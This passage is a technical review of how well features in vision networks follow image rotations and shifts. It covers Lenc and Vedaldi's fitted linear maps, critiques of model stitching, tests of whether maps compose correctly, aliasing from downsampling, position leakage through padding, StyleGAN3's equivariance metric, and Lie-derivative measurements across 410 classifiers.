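In all three networks, the early layers followed the transformations well and the fully connected layers followed them worst. ResNet-50 stayed equivariant deeper into the network than the other two. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to its spatial grid, which it keeps until just before the final classification layer. Their explanation is reasonable, but ResNet-50 also has many more layers and adds each block's input to its output, so comparing three networks cannot isolate the effect of the grid.

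The journal version also includes a cleaner test of invariance that needs no score or tolerance. It compares the full map with $P_g$ alone, which only moves grid positions. If $P_g$ does as well as the full map, the channels are already invariant in the weaker sense. For horizontal flips, the gap between the two closed gradually with depth, consistent with the channel counts.

In the early layers, applying $P_g$ alone made classification much worse, and Lenc and Vedaldi call these layers "anti-invariant". The likely cause is the mismatch shown earlier with the ring of strokes. $P_g$ moves the positions without exchanging the edge channels, so every edge is in the right place but has the wrong orientation. The later layers then receive a combination of positions and orientations that hardly any photograph would produce.

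### When better classification means worse reconstruction

For vertical flips, Lenc and Vedaldi compared maps trained on classification labels, using the task loss, with maps fitted by forward selection, which minimises the reconstruction error. At Conv1 and Conv2, forward selection needed fewer photographs, reconstructed the features better and gave about the same classification error. From Conv3 onwards, the task loss gave a much lower classification error, although forward selection still had a significantly lower reconstruction error.

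The two fits differed in more than their criterion. Forward selection used at most 25 inputs per value, while the map trained on labels used whole filters and more photographs. The journal version adds an intermediate map, trained without labels on many photographs to reduce the squared distance after the rectifier. It classified slightly better than forward selection, possibly because of the extra data, and slightly worse than the map trained on labels. These small differences are hard to reconcile with the label-trained map having "much lower" error than forward selection, but they suggest that labels were responsible for only part of the gap.

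### Whether the inserted layer relearned the task

A map trained on labels need not restore the features of the upright photograph. If it doesn't, the error of 0.53 at Conv5 partly reflects what the inserted layer learned, and AlexNet is less equivariant than it seems.

Most of the evidence on mapping late features back to earlier layers comes from model stitching. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small ResNets can reach high accuracy when a stitch feeds features from a late layer into a much earlier one. Lenc and Vedaldi saw a similar effect earlier in a variant of AlexNet and took it to mean that a linear map can undo several layers. Hernandez and colleagues suspect instead that the stitch produces different features that happen to give similar results.

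*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* supports this suspicion with a test on two networks, one trained to classify plain coloured squares and the other to classify grey handwritten digits. A stitch between them, trained on the squares with each colour standing for a digit, reached 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits. The squares contained no digit shapes, so the stitch cannot have been passing on information about those shapes.

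To examine the features that stitches produce, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to tell the features of ordinary images from unusual ones. In most cases the detectors could separate the features of stitches trained on labels almost completely from real ones, even though the stitched networks usually classified well. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the same layer of another network. Stitches fitted by reconstruction error produced ordinary-looking features whenever they classified well.

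The main defence of training on labels is that the inserted layer is too simple to learn much. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak make this argument in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), where the layer has very low capacity and only aligns the features. Csiszárik and colleagues report in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that a single affine layer can often join two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, with little loss of accuracy. Similar features would explain that result, but the coloured squares show that a simple layer can also succeed when the features are not similar.

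Reconstruction error is also an incomplete measure. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) call label training too "forgiving" and direct matching of features too "penalizing", because direct matching ignores which differences matter to later layers. They stitched an ordinary image classifier to one that had learned to rely on a single coloured pixel that revealed the class. Both criteria rated the two networks as highly similar in deep layers.

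The remedy from Athanasiadis and colleagues changes the images used to fit the stitch. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until the first network gives it almost the same features as a real photograph. They fit the stitch on such images, using the second network's responses to them as targets, and test it on real photographs. If the second network responds differently to the adjusted image and the photograph, the stitch is fitted to the wrong output for the photograph. With this method, the apparent similarity to the pixel-reading network fell to chance in deep layers. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their measure against.

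One could adapt this idea to rotation by finding two images with nearly equal features, rotating both, and checking whether their features still agree. The blank image and the stripes failed this check for a single Sobel filter. The check requires no fitted map, so there would be no inserted layer to learn the task.

This objection applies to some AlexNet layers more than others. It matters little at Conv1 and Conv2, at least for vertical flips, because maps fitted without labels classified about as well. Relearning is also harder at these layers because early features are far from sorted by class. In the noise experiment of *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, by contrast, each class had its own random vector, so the stitch started with features that already identified the class. Deep layers of a classifier are closer to that case, so the Conv5 figure is the least reliable. However, relearning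 can only make a layer look more equivariant than it is. If relearning was greatest at Conv5, equivariance declines more steeply with depth than the table shows.

Other results from Lenc and Vedaldi limit how much the layer could have learned. For horizontal flips, it was also trained on labels, but it never reduced the error below the original 0.43. This is weak evidence, because AlexNet had already been trained on the same labels, which left little room for improvement. None of their stitches from VGG-16 into ResNet-50 brought the error below 0.90, so a linear layer trained on ImageNet labels does not always succeed.

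They also turned mapped features back into pictures, using maps trained on labels. They judged these pictures better than those made by moving feature positions alone, and nearly always better than pictures made from the transformed image's true features, even though the map is supposed to reproduce those features.

Lenc and Vedaldi did not run a more direct control, which would be to repeat the fit with an untrained network. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes measuring unwanted learning by stitching from a randomly initialised network. For AlexNet, this would mean giving the first layers random weights and fitting the same transformation layer to their output. Any accuracy gained would come from the inserted layer and the frozen later layers, or from structure that even random filters preserve.

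### Estimating the tilt of a cat's head

The cat-head experiment avoids the problem, because its maps came from forward selection, without class labels. Lenc and Vedaldi ran it on Conv3, Conv4 and Conv5 as well as on HOG. Average errors for the direct method and the fitted maps, in degrees, were:

| Features | As taken, direct | As taken, maps | Randomly rotated, direct | Randomly rotated, maps |
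|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 15.0 |
| Conv4 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
| Conv5 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 17.4 |

For comparison, always giving the same answer is off by 23.8 and 86.9 degrees. The candidate angles were 10 degrees apart, so even a perfect method would be off by about 2.5 degrees because of rounding.

With the fitted maps, the score for each angle is a different weighted sum of the same features. A linear readout of Conv5 can therefore estimate the tilt of a cat's head with an average error of 17.4 degrees, slightly better than the 19.1 degrees for HOG with its own fitted maps. Most of the Conv5 channels that failed the invariance test for quarter turns presumably carry some information about the tilt.

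The maps were also faster, taking 5.7 to 7.0 milliseconds per transformation, compared with 59.4 to 70.1 for the direct method. The speed-up was 8.6 times at Conv3 and 12.3 times at Conv5. In a harder version of the task, the candidates were general affine poses. The error was the average distance between the predicted and true positions of the eyes and nose, measured relative to a standard face. The maps had errors of 0.26 to 0.28, compared with 0.24 to 0.25 for the direct method and 0.35 for a constant guess.

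The test set had only 300 photographs of one kind of animal, so small differences, such as the maps' apparent advantage at Conv3 on unrotated photographs, may be noise. The maps also used only five inputs per value, whereas 25 had worked best for AlexNet's early layers, so denser maps might have done better. On the rotated photographs, the five-input maps added 1.8 degrees of error at Conv3, 2.5 at Conv4 and 4.5 at Conv5. The decline with depth therefore appears even when the maps are fitted without labels.

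## One fitted map for many angles and movements

Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a separate matrix for each transformation, so nothing ties their matrix for 90 degrees to the one for 180. In an equivariant layer the maps have to compose ($M_{gh}=M_gM_h$), because for any transformations $g$ and $h$

$$\phi(ghx)\approx M_g\,\phi(hx)\approx M_gM_h\,\phi(x).$$

The first step applies $M_g$ to the features of $hx$, an image that has already been moved. If $M_g$ was fitted and tested only on upright photographs, a good fit doesn't show that it works on these features. Multiplying fitted maps tests whether it does.

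Quarter turns form a cyclic group, so repeating one member generates all the others. A single matrix $M$ fitted for one quarter turn should therefore also give $M^2$ for a half turn and $M^3$ for three quarters, with $M^4=I$ because four quarter turns restore the image. If $M^4=I$ holds, the features split into three kinds of combinations. Some stay the same under a quarter turn, some change sign, and some form pairs that rotate into each other, as the Sobel pair does. Correct composition is evidence of equivariance only if $M$ also fits the features well, because the identity matrix composes perfectly while predicting that rotation changes nothing.

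### A good fit that fails when squared

For the Sobel pair $(a,b)$, the correct matrix for a counterclockwise quarter turn has rows $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. Suppose we estimate it from landscape photographs in which brightness always increases upwards, towards the sky, and never sideways. Every upright image then has features $(0,b)$, and turning it puts the sky on the left, which gives $(-b,0)$. Ridge regression with a very small penalty returns, almost exactly,

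$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\qquad M^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first column of $M$ multiplies a value that is always zero in these photographs, so they do not constrain it and the penalty sets it to zero. $M$ predicts the quarter turn almost perfectly, even for new landscapes. But for the half turn, $M^2$ predicts $(0,0)$, the features of a blank image. The correct features are $(0,-b)$, because the sky is now at the bottom. Adding sideways landscapes to the starting images would fix this.

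Small errors also build up over repeated turns. Suppose the fitted matrix is the correct one multiplied by 0.9 because the penalty was too strong. After one turn, $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true features that the prediction accounts for, is 0.99. After four turns, the predicted features have $0.9^4$, or 66%, of their original strength, and $R^2$ is 0.88.

### One matrix for all the quarter turns

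In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) fitted a single matrix to all quarter turns at once. Their images were synthetic, 64 by 64 pixels, with one of eight shapes in each quadrant. They trained two autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on 10,000 of these images with random quarter turns. One was convolutional and the other a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers.

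The middle layer studied in both networks has 256 values. Even in the convolutional network, this layer has no spatial grid, because its filters cover the entire previous feature map. There are no positions to shift beforehand, so $M$ has to account for the changes in position and orientation together.

They started $M$ at the identity and minimised the average of

$$\big\|\phi(g^px)-M^p\phi(x)\big\|^2,\qquad p=1,2,3,4,$$

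over the images and the four powers. The fitted matrix reached an average $R^2$ of 0.987. For comparison, the identity matrix scored 0.05 for the convolutional network and 0.49 for the MLP.

Neither layer is invariant, then, or the identity would have scored close to 1. But the 0.05 does not mean that the features before and after a turn are almost unrelated. If a feature has the same mean and variance before and after, and the two versions have correlation $c$, the identity's $R^2$ is $2c-1$. Unrelated features would score −1. On this reading, 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53 and 0.49 to about 0.75, so both layers keep part of their response under rotation and the MLP keeps more. (If the averages include the full turn, for which the identity is exactly right, the correlations for the other three turns are lower.)

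Erdogan and Lucic did not impose $M^4=I$, which they suggest as a possible improvement, but their objective encourages it. At $p=4$ the image is back in its original orientation, so that term penalises any difference between $M^4\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x)$. The terms for $p=2$ and $p=3$ rule out the failure in the landscape example. Erdogan and Lucic do not report how close $M^4$ came to the identity, but the average across the turns is high, so it is unlikely that errors compounded much.

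The images may have made the task easy because, unlike photographs, they are built from a short list of parts. Each quadrant has 28 possible contents, counting each orientation separately, so every image is a sum of four patterns from a list of 112. A quarter turn only permutes the list. A layer with 256 values has room to give every pattern its own direction, and if it did, an exact linear $M$ would exist.

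Erdogan and Lucic then built $M$ into a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate direction for each orientation of a shape. Their version gives all four rotations of an image the same code, reconstructs the unrotated image's features from that code, and applies $M^p$ to get the features of each rotated version.

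They tested it on 180 yes-or-no questions about which shapes an image contained, where they were, and at what orientation. Classifiers answered these better from its reconstructed features than from those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, including one with four times as many directions. Only an ordinary autoencoder with a more powerful encoder matched it, and only when the codes were least sparse. Its codes alone were worse for questions about position and orientation, because the codes leave out that information by design. It also balanced sparsity and accurate reconstruction less well than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

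### Movements of the camera

Ten years earlier, in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, Jayaraman and Grauman (2015) applied the composition argument to a moving camera. They trained features to be equivariant, whereas Lenc and Vedaldi measured existing features. Their training objective rewards a matrix $M_g$ for mapping the features of one view to those of the view after movement $g$. It also penalises $M_g$ for mapping them close to the features of a view reached by some other movement, because otherwise a network could satisfy the objective by setting every feature to zero. If $M_r$ handles a turn to the right and $M_u$ a turn upwards, $M_rM_u$ should handle the diagonal movement, so a few basic movements would be enough for training.

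They measured the result by a normalised error,

$$\rho_g=\text{average of}\quad\frac{\|\phi(x)-M'_g\,\phi(gx)\|}{\|\phi(x)-\phi(gx)\|},$$

where $M'_g$ carries the features of the moved view back to those of the original. The numerator is the error that remains after mapping, and the denominator is the change that the movement caused. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that the map is no better than leaving the features alone.

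Without the denominator, a layer could score well because its values are small, since halving every feature halves the numerator. It could also score well because its features hardly change with the movement. But in a nearly invariant layer the denominator is tiny, so $\rho_g$ can be large even when the absolute error is negligible.

The main test used NORB, a collection of 24,300 photographs of 25 toys taken from systematically varied camera positions. The basic movements were 5 degrees up and 20 degrees to the right, and the new ones were up and right, up and left, and down and right. These are the average errors for networks with different training:

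| Training | Basic movements | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariance only | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| Similar features for neighbouring views only | 0.375 | 0.453 |
| Recognising toys and equivariance | 0.608 | 0.698 |
| Recognising toys only | 0.924 | 0.915 |

The method in the second row encourages invariance, so a smaller denominator may explain part of its disadvantage. The network in the last row is the closest to an ordinary classifier, and the best linear map removed less than a tenth of the change for that network. Adding the recognition task undid most of the equivariance the first network had learned.

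In the first three rows, new combinations had somewhat higher errors than basic movements, but they were also larger. In the third row, the error was 0.53 for 5 degrees up, 0.68 for 20 degrees right, and between 0.69 and 0.71 for the combinations. Jayaraman and Grauman conclude that the error depends on the size of a movement, not on whether it was absent from training.

This is weaker evidence for composition than it appears. Each combination was scored by fitting a new matrix to it by least squares, rather than by multiplying $M_r$ by $M_u$. The low errors show that some linear map fits each combination, but the product could still fit poorly. The test photographs also showed the same 25 toys as the training photographs, so the result covers only new views of those toys.

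### Repeated maps in large pretrained models

No published work appears to have fitted one matrix whose powers reproduce the quarter turns in a large pretrained vision model. Erdogan and Lucic list larger models as an open question. Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) ran the closest test in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, where they multiplied their fitted maps together.

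They rendered seven scanned objects, such as a rabbit and a dragon, on a black background, and moved them in random sequences of up to 20 steps. For each of six possible steps they fitted one linear map on single steps. They then applied the maps in sequence to the features of the starting image and compared the result with the true features of the final image. The scores below are $1-R^2$, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average features:

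| Movements | Steps | ViT-Base | DINOv2-Base | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Shifts | 20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Shifts and turns in the image plane | 5 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Shifts and turns in the image plane | 20 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Rotations in three dimensions | 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Rotations in three dimensions | 20 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

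ViT and DINOv2 are vision transformers, ViT trained with labels and DINOv2 without them, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. In all three, the error stayed low when shifts were chained. Adding rotations in the image plane raised the error considerably, but most of that error was already present after five steps.

The table probably overstates how well the maps work. The long sequences came from the same random walks as the single steps used for fitting, so the test contained no new views. The average presumably also covers all seven objects, in which case a map scores higher for preserving which object is in the picture.

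A separate test on DINOv2, with one object at a time, gave an $R^2$ of 0.79 for a single shift of 10 pixels and 0.45 for a single quarter turn. The features were one vector of 768 values for the whole image, with no grid to rearrange. The regression may also have overfitted, since it had no regularization penalty and about 2,400 training pairs for 769 unknowns per output.

Lyu and colleagues also fitted orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, and the score for the quarter turn fell to 0.20. For some three-dimensional rotations it was below zero, which they take as confirmation that no valid linear map exists. That goes too far, because a map can compose perfectly without being orthogonal. If the first Sobel channel is recorded in units half as large, so that its values double, the quarter turn becomes

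$$M=\begin{bmatrix}0&-2\\\tfrac12&0\end{bmatrix},$$

which stretches some vectors and shrinks others but still satisfies $M^4=I$.

They explain the failure on three-dimensional rotations with a theorem from computational complexity that a network of fixed depth cannot keep track of arbitrarily long sequences of such rotations. The theorem probably does not apply here, because the network receives only the final image, in which the rendering program has already combined the rotations. A simpler explanation is that the maps fit poorly even for a single rotation out of the image plane, with an $R^2$ between 0.27 and 0.36.

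*How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* keeps the spatial grid of features and fits separate maps for rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It does this for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and for the transformers SwinV2 and DINOv3. Each map is in effect a transformation layer with $1\times1$ filters.

In ConvNeXt's last stage, the predicted and true changes in the features pointed in nearly the same direction for rotations and other global edits, with an average cosine of 0.82 to 0.87 (1 would be exactly the same direction). But over all the edits tested, the linear maps underestimated large changes, and the predicted size grew by only 0.77 for each unit of true size. Orthogonal matrices again worked on some images and failed on others, while ridge regression did about as well as the trained maps.

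*How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* also applies some of its maps in sequence. A map that turns bedding blue still worked on ConvNeXt features that another map had already rotated by 90 degrees, although its training photographs included no rotated bedrooms. A longer sequence came closer to testing the condition $M^{|G|}=I$, but for colour instead of rotation. Applying a map for a 10-degree hue shift 36 times should return every colour to its starting point, but this eventually failed for every starting image. The paper gives two causes, which are also the two faults in the Sobel examples: the training photographs did not cover all the hues, and errors accumulated with each application. It does not report the corresponding test for rotation, which would compare the square of the 90-degree map with the 180-degree map and need no further fitting.

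## Why convolutional features do not shift exactly with the image

The maps that Lyu and colleagues fitted worked much better for shifts than for rotations. For shifts, one can also test a layer without fitting a map, because the correct map is known in advance. When the input to a convolution shifts by whole pixels, the output shifts with it because the weights are the same at every position. A rectifier preserves this property because it acts on each position separately. $M_g$ should therefore shift every channel across the grid and act as the identity on the channels. To measure the error, one shifts the image, computes its features, shifts them back and compares them with the features of the original image.

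Features in trained convolutional networks do not shift exactly with the image because the networks downsample their feature maps and pad the borders. When the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, the rectifier adds further error.

### Keeping every second value

Most networks coarsen the feature grid several times, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the image. A layer with stride 2, for instance, computes its output only at every second position. Keeping the first and third values of the row 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0. If the row shifts by one place, with the last value wrapping round to the front, it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same positions give 1, 1.

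No single map that works for every image can turn 0, 0 into 1, 1. A row of zeros also gives 0, 0, and still does after the shift, so the same map would also have to leave 0, 0 unchanged. The single Sobel filter failed in the same way under a quarter turn.

This distortion is aliasing, which occurs when samples are too far apart to capture the detail in a signal. A grid can represent waves with at most half as many cycles as it has positions. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 is at this limit, with two cycles in four positions. Sampling every second position leaves two positions, which can hold only one cycle, so the result is constant, either 0, 0 or 1, 1 depending on where the samples fall.

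A shift of two places preserves equivariance because the same values are sampled and their positions in the output move by one. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, calls this periodic equivariance. The period doubles each time the network halves its grid. In AlexNet's deeper convolutional layers, where neighbouring sites are 16 pixels apart, the design guarantees exact equivariance only for shifts by multiples of 16 pixels in both directions, which is one shift in 256.

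Zhang measured equivariance directly in a VGG network with five pooling layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Both the images and the filters wrapped around at the edges, so borders could not contribute to the error. For every possible shift, Zhang enlarged each feature map to the size of the image and computed the cosine distance between the shifted features of the original image and the features of the shifted image. All layers before the first downsampling were perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance was exact only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and this multiple doubled at each later pooling layer, as expected.

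The pooling layers in this network keep the largest value in each window. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang splits the operation into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, giving 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which still follows shifts. The second drops every second value, and only then does the output stop following them. Blurring the row between the two steps reduces this problem. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the results for the original and shifted rows become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer but still not equal. Blurring can also erase detail. It turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1 into a uniform ½, which follows every shift but no longer contains the pattern.

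To see how much this matters for the output, Zhang measured consistency, the share of photographs that receive the same label under two random shifts. These are the percentages for VGG on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on randomly shifted photographs:

| Width of blur | Accuracy, no shifts in training | Consistency, no shifts in training | Accuracy, shifts in training | Consistency, shifts in training |
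|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 87.4 | 88.1 | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| 3 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 98.0 |
| 5 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| 7 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 93.2 | 98.8 |

Training on shifted photographs improved consistency about as much as using a blur of width 5 without shifted photographs. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where the same blur raised the consistency of ResNet-50 by 2.1 percentage points. The three blurs that Zhang tried there raised its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

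In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested the blurred ImageNet networks with their own procedures and found a relatively small effect. The networks were stable on photographs that resembled their training data, but on unusual ones, a one-pixel shift still changed the top label up to 20% of the time.

Vision transformers coarsen the grid in their first step, when they cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiply each patch by the same matrix. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this patch embedding is a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch width. With 16-pixel patches, moving the image by 16 pixels moves whole patches to new positions, but moving it by one pixel changes the content of every patch.

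### How padding reveals position

A filter centred on a border pixel extends past the edge of the image, and most networks fill in the missing values with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) shows that this padding allows a convolution to detect absolute position, even though its weights are the same everywhere.

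A filter that replaces each pixel with its right-hand neighbour moves every pattern one place to the left. A bright pixel at the left end of the row lands outside the grid and disappears. The maximum over the output row is therefore 0 if the bright pixel started at the left end and 1 if it started anywhere else. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network of this type, with a single 5 by 5 filter followed by a maximum over all positions. It learned to tell perfectly whether a patch was in the top left or the bottom right corner.

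They then tested how far from the border this effect reaches. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, placed each in the top left and bottom right corners of a 112 by 112 black square, and added a black margin of up to 512 pixels on every side. A network in which each output depends on only 33 by 33 pixels could tell which corner the photograph was in only when it was near the border. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a margin of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224 by 224 ImageNet input is more than 112 pixels from the border, so border effects can reach the entire image.

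Training appears to strengthen the effect. Kayhan and van Gemert froze the convolutional weights and trained only the final classifier. Networks with random convolutional weights identified the corner at fairly short distances, and networks pretrained on ImageNet did so from further away. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) also reports that the pattern left by padding is much stronger in trained networks than in random ones.

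The type of padding matters too. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared networks trained with different types and found more position information with zeros than with reflected, repeated or wrapped-round pixels. Kayhan and van Gemert suggest keeping the zeros but enlarging the output grid so that every filter weight is applied to every pixel. They tested this on coloured squares against a black background. *Unveiling The Mask* objects that zeros are the ideal padding for that test because they continue the black background seamlessly. It also shows that a network in the test could still use absolute position. The objection about zeros is weaker for the corner experiment, where a seamless border should make the corner harder to identify.

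Image generators also use the position information that zero padding provides. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) mathematically describes generators that turn noise into an image in many small steps. With zero padding, the zeros around a pixel indicate whether it lies at an edge, in a corner or in the interior, and the theory matches it only to training patches from the same kind of place. The channel values therefore contain part of the position, which shifting the feature grid cannot correct.

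### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

Cameras and objects rarely move by whole pixels. Shifting a grid of values by half a pixel requires interpolating between them, usually with the smoothest curve through the values, meaning the one with no waves finer than the grid can represent. Convolution commutes with fractional shifts made this way, but the rectifier does not.

A wave with one cycle in four positions can have the values 1, 0, −1, 0. The rectifier turns them into 1, 0, 0, 0, which average 0.25. If the wave first moves by half a pixel, its values are 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and the rectifier turns them into 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, which average 0.35. Shifting a curve cannot change its average, so the second output is not a shifted copy of the first.

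The rectifier cuts the wave off at zero, creating a sharp corner that contains waves of arbitrarily high frequency. One of these completes exactly one cycle between neighbouring positions, so it has the same value at all of them and looks like a constant. This constant rises or falls as the original wave moves. Tests that shift the image only by whole pixels cannot detect this error.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied the effect in StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. As a face moved, details such as hair stayed fixed to the pixel grid. They trace this to aliasing, which training can amplify until the network can use it as a reference for absolute position. Their remedy for the rectifier is to enlarge the grid (doubling it was enough), apply the rectifier there, remove detail too fine for the original grid, and shrink the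 result.

Their metric, EQ-T, applies the direct test to the whole generator. They replaced StyleGAN2's fixed starting grid with a set of smooth waves, which one can shift exactly. Shifting these waves should shift the finished picture by the corresponding amount, and EQ-T compares the result with a shifted copy of the original picture:

$$\text{EQ-T}=10\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}^2}{\text{mean squared difference}}.$$

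$I_{\max}$ is the range of brightness values, here 2, because they run from −1 to 1. The average covers 50,000 random pictures, shifted by whole pixels up to an eighth of their width, and only the area that both versions share. The unit is the decibel, and each additional 20 decibels means that the typical error is ten times smaller. EQ-T$_{\text{frac}}$ is the same measure for fractional shifts. The rows below are successive versions of the generator, except that the last two are alternative final designs:

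| Generator | EQ-T | Typical error, share of range | EQ-T$_{\text{frac}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with waves as input | 16.2 | 15% | 16.3 |
| Simplified | 19.5 | 11% | 19.6 |
| Better borders and upsampling | 24.6 | 5.9% | 24.7 |
| Filtered rectifiers | 30.6 | 3.0% | 30.7 |
| Stronger removal of fine detail | 43.9 | 0.6% | 42.2 |
| StyleGAN3-T | 63.0 | 0.07% | 46.4 |
| StyleGAN3-R, also built for rotation | 66.7 | 0.05% | 45.9 |

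Filtering the rectifiers halved the error, even for whole-pixel shifts. This is probably because a generator starts on a much coarser grid than it finishes on, so a one-pixel shift in the final image is only a small fraction of a position in the early layers. Image quality got worse in some of the middle versions, but both final designs scored slightly better than StyleGAN2.

EQ-T$_{\text{frac}}$ never rose above 50 decibels. Karras and colleagues explain that the reference image also has to move by a fraction of a pixel, and that every method of doing this blurs or distorts it slightly. Above about 40 decibels, the score partly reflects a mismatch between the generator and the shifting method.

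### The Lie derivative

With any of these tests, one has to choose how far to shift the image. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the choice by measuring how fast the error grows as the image starts to move. Write $T_t$ for a shift by a fraction $t$ of the image's width, and $\phi$ for the network. The procedure is:

1. Shift the image by $t$.
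2. Apply the network.
3. Shift the output back by $t$. If the output is a list of class probabilities, which has no grid, leave it alone.
4. Take the derivative of the result with respect to $t$ at $t=0$.

In symbols, the Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal L\phi(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}T_{-t}\,\phi(T_t\,x).$$

For an equivariant network, steps 1 and 3 cancel, so the result is $\phi(x)$ for every $t$ and its derivative is zero. Conversely, if the derivative is zero for every image and in every direction, the network is equivariant to shifts of any size, because a large shift consists of many tiny ones. If the derivative is small but not zero, the error for a large shift may still be large. The same procedure works for rotation, with a small angle in place of $t$.

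Gruver and colleagues summarise a network's equivariance in one number, the local equivariance error (LEE). It is the squared length of $\mathcal L\phi(x)$ divided by the number of output values, averaged over images. For a classifier, the outputs are class probabilities, so all networks share a scale. A network that gives the same output for every image would score a perfect 0. Later work has also found cases in which LEE ranks models wrongly.

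Aliasing can make a wave with $n$ cycles across the image look like a wave with $n'$ cycles on a coarser grid. Shifting the image by $t$ multiplies the wave by $e^{-2\pi i n t}$, and shifting the coarse version back multiplies it by $e^{2\pi i n' t}$. Together, the two shifts leave a factor of $e^{-2\pi i(n-n')t}$. The error is the size of this factor's derivative at $t=0$, which is $2\pi|n-n'|$. If the coarse grid can represent the wave, then $n'=n$ and the error is zero.

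For example, a wave with three cycles in eight positions is within the limit of four. Keeping every second position reduces the limit to two, so the wave looks like one with a single cycle running the other way ($n'=-1$). When the image moves right, the coarse wave moves left three times as far. The spokes of a wheel can appear to turn backwards in a film for the same reason.

Because it is a derivative, the measure obeys the chain rule. If layer $h$ comes first and $f$ second, then

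$$\mathcal L(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal Lf)(h(x))+J_f\,(\mathcal Lh)(x),$$

where the matrix $J_f$ describes how small changes in the input of $f$ affect its output. The first term is the error that $f$ itself introduces. The second is the error from $h$, which $f$ may amplify or reduce. Repeating this step splits the error of a whole network into one contribution per layer, all expressed as changes in the class probabilities. Contributions from different layers can cancel, so their sizes may add up to more than the total.

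Gruver and colleagues also tried to break down the equivariance error by layer using fractional shifts, but the result depended heavily on how they adjusted for the layers' different sizes. Whole-pixel shifts did not detect any of the error from the rectifiers.

### Results for 410 pretrained models

In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from rectifiers and similar functions. In vision transformers and in mixers, which also cut the image into patches but have no attention, the patch embedding contributed most. The other non-linear operations, including attention and normalisation, contributed the rest in roughly equal parts. These breakdowns average only 20 photographs, but they fit the causes described above. In ResNet-50, each operation's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the main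 cause there too. Borders alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Gruver and colleagues measured local equivariance error (LEE) for 410 image classifiers. More accurate models had clearly lower errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers or mixers, although only the convolutional networks are designed to favour equivariance to shifts. Many trained transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. The trends were similar for ordinary shifts of up to 10 pixels.

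Within a family of models, larger versions had lower errors, and so did a version trained on more data. Zhang's blur reduced the error of ResNet-50, but scale and better training had larger effects in other models. This agrees with the modest benefit that Azulay and Weiss found on ImageNet. One of the better training methods blends photographs and pastes pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

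Equivariance errors were higher on new photographs than on the training photographs, and higher still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers. Azulay and Weiss found a similar sensitivity on unusual images. If equivariance came from the network's design alone, it should not depend so much on the subject of the picture.

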